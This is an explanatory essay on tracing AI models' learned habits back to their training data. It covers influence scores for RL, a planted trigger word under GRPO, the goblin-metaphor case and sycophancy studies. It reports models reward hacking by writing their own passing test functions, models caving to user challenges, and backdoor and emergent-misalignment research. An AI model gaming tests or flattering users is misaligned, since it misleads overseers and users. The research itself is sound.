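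This can also make a harmful record helpful. Suppose a record shifts two parameters by −3 and 2, and the target rises equally with both, so the immediate effect is −1. If curvature shrinks the first shift by a fifth at each update and leaves the second alone, the effect after five updates is about +1. We don't know whether this happened to the lander, but the example shows that a score can change sign even if later data stay the same.

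The B term covers the sampling effect, which arises because the shifted policy collects different data. Without this term, RL-IF estimates the effect under replay; adding it is meant to estimate the effect under re-collection. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimization effect, and that the gap between them grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This fits Rege's result that the two counterfactuals move closer together as learning steps shrink. But the proof assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the record, and no training run can follow that schedule for every record at once.

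In practice, RL-IF also simplifies the sampling effect by replacing P(x) with the policy's probability of the recorded action in the recorded situation. This accounts for different choices in the same situations, but not for how those choices lead to different situations later. The simplified term would therefore miss how juice led the baby to biscuits.

### How well the scores predict retraining

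Liu and colleagues tested the scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The effect of one record was too small to measure reliably, so they removed 4,096 records at a time. For each of 100 random sets, they retrained the agent 32 times without that set, let the retrained agents collect new data, and averaged the results. They added up the scores in each set and checked whether sets with higher totals also had larger measured effects. The test used a version of PPO that penalizes large policy changes instead of clipping them, because the scoring method relies on smooth slopes and works poorly with the sharp corner that clipping creates.

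| Method | Rank correlation, Ant | Rank correlation, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put all the sets in the right order. RL-IF does better than TracIn, but its correlation of 0.2 is weak. The predicted ranks account for only about 4% of the variation in the actual ranks. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and we used RL-IF to guess which of two randomly chosen sets would have the larger effect, we would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

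Data attribution can do far better in supervised learning. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used the same kind of test on an image classifier, removing a random 1% of the training data. Its method had a correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for the earlier methods tested. Ilyas and Engstrom calculated the exact first-order effect of each example and kept all the randomness in training fixed, including the starting parameters and the order of the data.

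The comparison is unfair to RL-IF in some ways. Walking robots that collect new data behave differently from run to run, and averaging over 32 runs may leave a lot of noise in the measured effects, which even perfect scores could not predict. Comparing the averages from half of the retrainings with those from the other half would show how high a correlation was possible. The removed sets were also large. If the test used the same settings as Liu and colleagues' filtering experiments, each set was half of all the records from the two rounds, and slopes predict the effect of such a big change poorly. Ilyas and Engstrom found that their predictions became less accurate as they removed more data.

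RL-IF did much better in easier tests. When Liu and colleagues held later data fixed, its estimates closely matched the effects of removing single records, and the match weakened only slowly over one to five rounds. TracIn's estimates matched well over one round but not over longer periods. In FrozenLake, they removed single records and let the agent collect new data. RL-IF's estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects when they included the sampling effect and 0.46 when they left it out. TracIn's correlation was 0.54, but this figure and the 0.46 varied a lot between runs. The sampling effect may matter more in FrozenLake because the learning rate was fifty times as high as for the walking robots.

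The Ant and HalfCheetah results therefore don't show that the sampling effect never matters. RL-IF captures only part of the effect, which also has little time to build up over two rounds, because a change to the first round can affect the data from only one later round.

### From two rounds to a whole training run

The correlations cover only two rounds of training, 0.4% of the 500 rounds for which Liu and colleagues trained Ant in their filtering experiments. They provide almost no evidence about whether RL-IF could trace a habit of the fully trained robot back to its earliest training. Errors in a first-order estimate can compound with each update, and small differences in the data the agent collects can change how later training goes, so scores that are accurate for the next two rounds could be useless for the next 200.

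The filtering results give an indirect hint about longer periods. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to drop harmful records in blocks of up to five rounds. Across six tasks, the agents performed about as well as with ordinary training while using 45 to 75% of the data, compared with 53 to 86% for one-round filtering. In Ant and HalfCheetah, looking further ahead helped up to about four or five rounds but brought no further benefit after that, and the longest periods sometimes made the selection slightly worse. This suggests that later rounds contain some useful information about a record, but it does not show that anyone can trace the record's influence through a whole run. Scores of this kind also failed in Nautiyal's controlled test on a language model, which is another reason for caution.

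For a small agent, a researcher may not need the scores. By Hu and colleagues' timings, all 100 rounds of the highway task take just under four minutes, so she could train 60 agents from start to finish in about four hours, with each collecting its own data. Twenty would train normally, 20 would skip every record of slowing down behind another car, and 20 would skip an equal number of records of slowing down elsewhere. If the second group were much less likely than the third to slow down behind a car, she would have evidence about how that habit formed over the whole of training.

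## A planted trigger word with a known cause

Retraining can show whether a set of experiences formed a habit, but a researcher must first choose the set. Attribution scores are supposed to help her choose. She can test them by planting a habit, keeping a list of the rewards that taught it, and checking whether the scores identify those rewards.

In October 2026, Nautiyal trained a language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", and released the tools as BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal was testing attribution methods, not shard theory, but the results bear directly on whether anyone could trace an influence to particular reinforcement events.

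### How GRPO compares answers

The model learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO relies on a critic to estimate how good an action was. GRPO has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

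Suppose the model writes four answers, and one gets a bonus of 8 while the rest get nothing. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so the rewarded answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If two answers get the bonus, they each have an advantage of 1 and the other two have −1. If all four get it, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

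In the usual version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding an answer that contains "QZXBT" also strengthens the other words in it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often sample far more answers per prompt for GRPO than for PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within the group. Nautiyal used groups of four answers.

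### Planting the habit

Nautiyal used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model couldn't earn a bonus for "QZXBT" if it never wrote the word, so Nautiyal began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples that paired the two words. He then trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step and 16,000 rollouts in total. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The answers that received the bonus are the known cause that an attribution method should find.

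Nautiyal measured the habit with 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for "QZXBT". By the end of training, the model used "QZXBT" in 100%, 40% and 70% of its replies in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

Judging by the published figures, the habit was probably already strong when the bonus began. On seed 0, 47% of the answers in the early steps earned the bonus. Since only half were eligible, about 94% of the eligible ones must have contained the word. Most of the answers that missed the bonus must have contained it too, and GRPO pushed the model away from those. A rewarded answer and an unrewarded one would then often differ only in eligibility, which was effectively random, so the text of an answer gives little clue to whether it strengthened the habit.

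### Removing the rewarded answers

Nautiyal's evidence that the rewarded answers caused the habit comes from earlier runs with a closely matched setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen other answers did not change the share on any seed.

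The causal reading of the historical criterion predicts this pattern. The experiment also meets two of the conditions for a full test, because the rule for choosing events was fixed in advance and the control group had the same number of events removed.

However, the test used only 20 prompts, so a drop of 0.15 means three fewer replies with the word, which could easily be chance if it were the only result. The exact zeros may partly reflect a ceiling. On seed 0, the unaltered model must have used the word on every prompt, because the share of replies with the word was still about 0.65 after a drop of 0.35. Removing answers that had pushed against the word could not raise that share further.

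Nautiyal attributes 0.65 of the habit to the supervised warm-up and only the last 0.35 to reinforcement, so most of the habit in that run did not come from reinforcement events.

Nautiyal does not say whether the retrained model wrote its own later answers, so it is unclear whether the result is a replay or a re-collection in Rege's sense. The earlier runs also predate checks on the training records. Those checks later caught a run that had resumed from an old checkpoint and mixed the records of two runs, although it appeared to have trained normally.

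### Finding the right steps but not the right answers

A gradient for this model has about 1.5 billion entries. To compare thousands of gradients, Nautiyal compressed each one to 65,536 numbers by assigning every entry a random sign and a random bucket, then summing the entries in each bucket. This roughly preserves inner products. An earlier version kept only the first 65,536 entries, which cover about 43 tokens of the model's vocabulary. The trigger was not among those tokens, so scores from that version were not evidence for or against any method.

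The main method tested was gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that TracIn and similar methods favor examples on which the model makes large errors, because those have large gradients. GAS divides each gradient by its length, so it compares only directions. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and two rollouts have gradients of (10, 10) and (2, 0). TracIn ranks the first rollout higher because the inner products with the target are 10 and 2. The cosines are 0.71 and 1, so the second ranks higher under GAS.

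In supervised learning, GAS can find planted examples very well. Hammoudeh and Lowd used it to look for examples an attacker had added to the training data of image, text and speech classifiers, and in some tests it found all of them with no false alarms.

Nautiyal scored the methods on the language model by ranking all the rollouts, taking as many from the top as there were rewarded answers (roughly 1,500), and calculating the share of these that had earned the bonus. "Trained steps" in the table are the early steps in which the model's parameters changed.

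| Ranking | All steps, seeds 0 / 1 / 2 | Trained steps, seeds 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 / 0.383 / 0.421 | 0.473 / 0.451 / 0.460 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 / 0.396 / 0.385 | 0.466 / 0.465 / 0.450 |
| Random order | 0.087 / 0.100 / 0.081 | 0.475 / 0.476 / 0.443 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 / 0.094 / 0.086 | 0.472 / 0.468 / 0.432 |

Over the whole run, GAS did four to five times as well as chance, and the other targeted methods did about the same. But a control that ranked by gradient size, without using "frobnitz" or "QZXBT", matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. Within the trained steps, every method was close to chance. Picking answers at random from the steps when the bonus was available would have been right 43 to 47% of the time, which is better than any of the methods did over the whole run.

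Gradient size is a useful clue because of how GRPO calculates advantages. A group changes the model only if its answers earned different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages in all such groups on a similar scale. In this experiment the bonus made the rewards differ, so a large gradient indicates that the bonus was active in that step. Ranking steps by gradient size would give the same list whatever habit the researcher was investigating, including the model's use of semicolons.

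Results within the trained steps were near chance because Nautiyal saved only one gradient per step, so all 16 answers in a step shared a score. If eight of them earned the bonus, no method could do better than eight out of sixteen for that step. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58. The results therefore cannot show whether the methods would have found the right answers if they had scored each one separately.

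### Scoring answers one at a time

Nautiyal tried this next but could not use the original answers, because the training logs stored them only as hashes, short codes that cannot be turned back into text. He instead generated new answers from the checkpoint saved at step 100. These had not been used to train the model, so the test could only show whether the gradient of an answer with "QZXBT" stands out from those of other answers to the same prompt, not which events had formed the habit.

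A method's score is the chance that it ranks an answer with the trigger word above one without it, so random ranking would score 0.5. On seed 2, GAS scored 0.669 and gradient size scored 0.721. Fluency, Nautiyal's term for the average log probability of the tokens in the answer, uses no gradients and scored 0.724. It did at least as well as every gradient method in the same sample at all three checkpoints.

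Fluency predicts the word because answers without it had become unusual for this model. By then, between 82 and 93% of the answers contained "QZXBT". A method that only detects unusual answers would therefore appear to detect the habit. As one would expect, fluency predicted the word least well at the checkpoint where the habit was least common.

To correct for this, Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. Nautiyal also changed the target to the gradient of a sentence containing "QZXBT" minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place.

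| Ranking (95% interval) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.57) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| Gradient size | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.62) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) |

A researcher might have concluded from seed 1 alone that the direction of the gradient reveals the habit and its size does not, and from seed 0 alone the opposite. Nautiyal had decided beforehand that GAS would pass if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. It did not pass on any seed, though it came close on seed 1, where the interval was 0.152 wide.

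That near miss did not replicate when the same seed-1 checkpoint generated a new set of answers. The GAS score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The intervals in the table did not indicate that this could happen because they reflect only the variation within one set of answers, not the variation between sets or between training runs.

### The signal in the trigger word

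Nautiyal took the gradient of only the "QZXBT" tokens in the model's answers and compared it with two targets. One came from "QZXBT" where it appeared naturally, in the middle of the model's sentences, and the other from "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply. On all three seeds, the gradient aligned better with the natural target. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with the natural target and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 with the artificial one. The −0.11 means that the artificial target pointed slightly away from the gradient on that seed.

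The second set of numbers matters for tracing a shard. A researcher who builds her target from an artificial prompt may measure parameters that the influence does not depend on in the contexts where it is normally active. She could then wrongly conclude that no past event contributed to the influence.

The positive result is less impressive. It compares gradients for writing a word with gradients for writing the same word in similar places, so some agreement is unsurprising. The model also uses the same parameters to read a token and to write it, and Nautiyal warns that the result may depend on this. Such a score also could not separate rewarded answers from unrewarded ones that contained the same word. The result does suggest scoring the word rather than the whole answer, because "QZXBT" takes up a small part of an answer and the gradient of the whole answer averages it with everything else.

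### How much one artificial word can show

The planted word made the right answer easy to know but also made attribution unnecessary. As Nautiyal points out, searching the log for "QZXBT" and checking the advantages would recover nearly all the rewarded answers. Attribution would be worth the effort when the cause does not resemble the effect.

Such cases exist in supervised training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date, in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example responses written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with a different model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. A text search would have been little use there, and leave-out retraining would have wrongly suggested that those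 examples did not matter.

Nautiyal's test was unusually hard in one respect, since the habit was near its ceiling and rewarded answers looked very similar to unrewarded ones. Attribution's failure on this simple cause therefore does not prove that it will fail on subtler ones. A habit that reinforcement built up slowly from almost nothing might be easier to trace. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describes such a habit. Supervised training planted a behavior that appeared at most 0.2% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to between 40 and 98% on familiar prompts.

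The evidence also comes from one small model, one algorithm and one saved checkpoint. GAS was the only attribution method Nautiyal tested on single answers with the fluency correction. The problem with gradient size depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it may be weaker under PPO. No reply to the paper or replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even so, the results show that a score well above chance from a single run is poor evidence that an attribution method has found the cause of a habit.

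### Other habits with known causes

Experimenters can also plant a cause without rewarding the habit itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion from "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and trained three models at each level.

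They then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. When suggestions had been right 10 or 25% of the time, the effect was close to zero at the end of training. One of the three models at 50% came to follow almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The reliability of the suggestions therefore affected whether the habit formed, but models with the same kind of history still ended up with different habits. A list of reinforcement events sorted by type would not have been enough to predict which models had the habit.

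There is no list of rewarded "suggestion-following" answers to recover in this experiment, because a correct answer earned the same reward whether the model had copied it or worked it out. Soubki and colleagues instead explain the habit at the level of all the answers the model might give. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

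ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 30% of answers have the trait and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as probable on average. The trait's share rises to 36%, and the covariance is 0.36 − 1 × 0.30, or 0.06.

When a trait can be determined from the text, the equation is true by definition, whatever caused the update. The experiments could therefore test only whether samples give a good estimate of the covariance. They do, and the final estimates were within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over seeds. The covariance is limited as a tracing tool because it shows which answers became more probable but not which rollouts caused the increase.

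Soubki and colleagues also applied the equation to 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve word problems. Features that initially tended to be active in correct answers generally became more active, and those that tended to be active in wrong answers became less active. Measuring features is closer to following a decision influence than counting words in the output is. But they trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always activated a feature to the same degree. The features became more or less active only because the model wrote different text. In ordinary training, the computations behind an influence would change as well.

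Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In supervised learning, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* that, without knowing what to look for, they could identify a trait planted in a teacher model's responses. Identifying a trait is different from finding the particular examples responsible for it.

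Attribution can also speed up training without tracing a habit to its source. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to drop harmful rollouts while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. On average, the model reached a given level of toxicity more than three times as fast as with ordinary training.

### What a claim about a shard's origin would need

Nautiyal ends with a checklist for attribution studies of reinforcement learning. Suppose a researcher has scored every rollout in a training run and claims that a certain shard came from the ones with the highest scores. Applied to her claim, the checklist would require the following:

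- Her scores have to beat a ranking by gradient size. It would also help to score the same rollouts for an unrelated influence, because if the two lists are nearly the same, the scores have found large updates and not the source of the shard.
- Before starting, she should work out the best result that her records allow and compare it with chance. If she has saved only one gradient per step, she cannot make claims about single rollouts.
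- Any compressed gradients must include the parameters that the influence uses. For a planted word she can check this from the vocabulary, but for a shard she first has to find the influence inside the network.
- She should build the target from situations in which the influence is normally active.
- Her scores have to beat a measure of how probable each rollout was under the policy. The test will be more informative at a checkpoint where the habit is still fairly uncommon.
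- She needs several training runs and several samples from each, with intervals that reflect both kinds of variation.

Single rollouts may be too small a unit even with all these controls. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) argues that the contribution of one training example cannot be isolated in reinforcement learning, so it treats all examples from one original source as a unit. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) found scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a model's pretraining text supported which abilities. Totals for 576 combinations of topic and format were more informative. When Riedl made the model unlearn high-scoring topics, the matching ability declined more than after random removals. Shard theory is about sets of similar events, so scoring groups would lose little, provided the researcher chose the grouping before seeing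 the scores.

A claim about origins also needs leave-out retraining, which is not on Nautiyal's checklist, and a measurement of what the model had learned before the first reward. For the "frobnitz" model, that would mean testing it on the 20 prompts right after the warm-up and again after training without the bonus. Comparing those results with the fully trained model's would show how much of the habit the bonus had added.

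## Two language-model habits: creature metaphors and sycophancy

Developers also have to trace habits that nobody deliberately trained into a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company searched for the reason its models kept mentioning goblins. Several research groups have tried to trace the origin of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None of them set out to test shard theory.

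Their work covers several kinds of training. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, often written by other models, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Only reinforcement learning produces reinforcement events, so results from supervised and preference training are relevant to the historical criterion by analogy.

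### From a word count to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few creature references asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing alone does not show which of the many differences between the new model and the old one mattered.

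Creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. Users could then choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) asking for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. This too is a correlation. The prompt asks for playful language, which might produce goblins even without training, and people who pick a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

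OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. This reward could plausibly have produced the habit, but playful answers may score higher and also happen to contain more goblins. Replacing each "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the reward, but OpenAI reports no such test.

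The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that creature mentions rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it is again a correlation, since some other part of the training could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would help to rule that out.

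OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's own answers as supervised training data. GPT-5.5's supervised data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Training a model to imitate such answers would strengthen the habit even where no reward had favored it. This is a second plausible mechanism, but finding the words in the data does not show how much they contributed to the habit.

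OpenAI's retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 caused creature mentions to fall, but it changed a prompt and did not retrain the model. If the former Nerdy conversations had continued and mentioned creatures at the same rate as other conversations, mentions would have dropped by about two thirds with no change to the model's parameters. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the problem, never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to instruct it not to. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in Codex, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

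OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It says this makes stray mentions of goblins less likely but gives no figures, and the effects of two changes made together would be hard to separate. It reports no retraining with individual factors left out, such as a comparison of two runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward. The reward probably caused much of the habit, since the mechanism is so direct, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

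### Why the habit did not stay with the prompt

Goblin metaphors were far more common under the Nerdy prompt, which seems to fit the prediction that an influence is strongest where reward built it up. But the prompt may have made them more common even before any reward, so a better test would be to compare how much training increased their frequency in each context.

Suppose training raises the share of answers with a goblin from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% elsewhere. In percentage points, the rise is 50 times as large under the Nerdy prompt. But in the softmax formula for competing influences, tripling any small probability requires adding about 1.1 to the score, so the new influence would be equally strong in both contexts. OpenAI found nearly equal proportional growth, which counts against the simple form of the prediction. This finding also weakens Turner's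 claim that shards cannot explain just any behavior, because limiting shards to rewarded contexts rules out little if rewards under one prompt can strengthen an influence under all prompts.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when habits spread in this way. They used supervised training to teach two small models to mention goblins, with the same system prompt on every example, and then tested the models under other prompts. They repeated this for 15 training prompts and four habits in all, which produced 120 trained models. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread to other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others. With a "playful mentor" training prompt, which sounds much like OpenAI's, the gap was 62 points, so the habit was mostly limited to that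 prompt.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its activity with no system prompt. Habits learned under prompts with a larger shift tended to spread less. The correlation, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. This suggests that "similar contexts" should mean contexts the network represents similarly. Researchers can measure this similarity before training, but may not be able to guess it from reading the prompts.

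The playful mentor result makes it more puzzling that OpenAI's goblin habit spread beyond the prompt it was trained under. Training history might partly explain it. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under another prompt, the average gap was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage, partly because the habit was already everywhere. But the first stage also narrowed the gap for a sycophantic habit taught afterwards, from 20.7 points to 7.4. Supervised data full of creatures could have had the same effect on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI presents no evidence about this.

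Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on programming problems where it could cheat by writing its own test function that passed any solution. Every training problem had the same system prompt. The trained model cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating, a difference well within the variation between runs. So the tendency to cheat was about as strong under a prompt where cheating had never been rewarded.

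They prevented this by adding a penalty for changing how the model answered when there was no system prompt. Cheating then stayed at or below 0.2% under all four prompts they tested, including the training prompt, and the model still became more accurate. They suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to try the trick, so there was little cheating for the reward to reinforce. If so, the penalty worked by changing which reinforcement events occurred, an effect that replay would miss.

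### Tracing a concentrated cause with a probe

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but when a habit has no distinctive word, researchers need another way to find the examples behind it. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed one for preference training, described in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The researchers started from an unplanned change in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. The researchers collected 150 such requests, each with a refusal from the model before preference training and a compliant answer from the model after it. They ran both answers through the earlier model, averaged its internal activity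 over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The probe is the mean of these differences, a direction that represents the change in behavior.

Each training pair also gets a direction, computed by subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the chosen one. The pair's score is the cosine between its direction and the probe. A high score means the chosen answer differs from the rejected one much as the new behavior differs from the old. Unlike the scores used on the planted trigger word, these scores need no gradients, and the method cost about a tenth as much as the gradient method Xiao and Aranguri compared it with.

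They then checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by the gradient method or by a language model asked to judge them. Both of those methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced the behavior by 78%. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused, so the pairs resembled the behavior they caused.

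This result provides the kind of causal evidence that the goblin investigation lacked, though for preference pairs rather than rewards. It was possible because Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes the individual answers in its preference data.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same probe method on OLMo 3, the next model in the series, and it failed. They measured sycophancy with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% after preference training. The rate stayed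 about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to increase

β · [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and β is a constant. Only the contrast between the two answers matters. In nearly half of the 260,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge.

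Blank and colleagues argue that the model being trained (the student) picks up this difference between its teachers. If one teacher writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of how much more likely the first teacher is than the second to write a given text. Learning from that reward makes the student more like the first teacher and less like the second, even in ways that no single pair shows. To test this, they trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the students. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% when Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

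The reversal is strong evidence that the contrast between the teachers caused the change. It is weaker evidence that the teachers' sycophancy in particular mattered, because larger models tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, and reversing the labels reverses both differences. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, which also suggests that the contrast matters.

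Someone reading the pairs would have expected them to make the model slightly less sycophantic. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. A language model that judged all the pairs classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time.

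Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. This is only limited evidence that the ranking was poor, because Blank and colleagues also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. The removal left at least 65,000 of the Qwen pairs, plus all the other data, so even a good ranking might have achieved little, as in the example of the hundred juice events.

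Their other test avoids this redundancy by training on small subsets. They used a different scoring method to pick the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage sycophancy most, then trained students on either these or 25,000 random pairs. The selected pairs increased sycophancy slightly more than the random ones, by less than three percentage points, and there was no difference with OLMo 3's own training settings. The same scoring method worked on another preference dataset. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread throughout the dataset. More than 70% of the data could be removed without affecting sycophancy, so a developer who relied on filtering would have to discard most of the dataset.

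### Sycophancy at other stages of training

Other researchers think sycophancy mostly originates before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints of three open models, including OLMo 3. After supervised training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

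The two studies disagree about the same model partly because they measure different habits. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after supervised training, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced by far the largest increase here but made no difference in the test by Blank and colleagues. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover several decision influences with different histories, and a researcher has to decide which one she means before looking for its causes. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the supervised data was written by stronger models that had been through preference training themselves. Some of the relevant reinforcement events may therefore have occurred while those models were being trained.

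Reinforcement learning can cause sycophancy as well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model by GRPO with another language model as the judge. For each of 20 agreeable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, the paper used two sets of grading instructions, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, told the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. After 1,000 steps, models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

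The paired runs differed only in the grading instructions, so a reward caused the difference. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random produced effects in both directions. The researchers did not try to find which rewarded answers were responsible.

### Emergent misalignment

Tracing is harder still when the behavior has little to do with the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Most of the evidence comes from supervised training, where the bad examples are known. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks such examples by their estimated effect on traits like "evil" and checks the ranking by retraining. Some examples did more harm than others in the same category. *The Unequal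 Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most harmful examples differ from model to model. Two models trained on the same events could therefore acquire the same trait from different ones.

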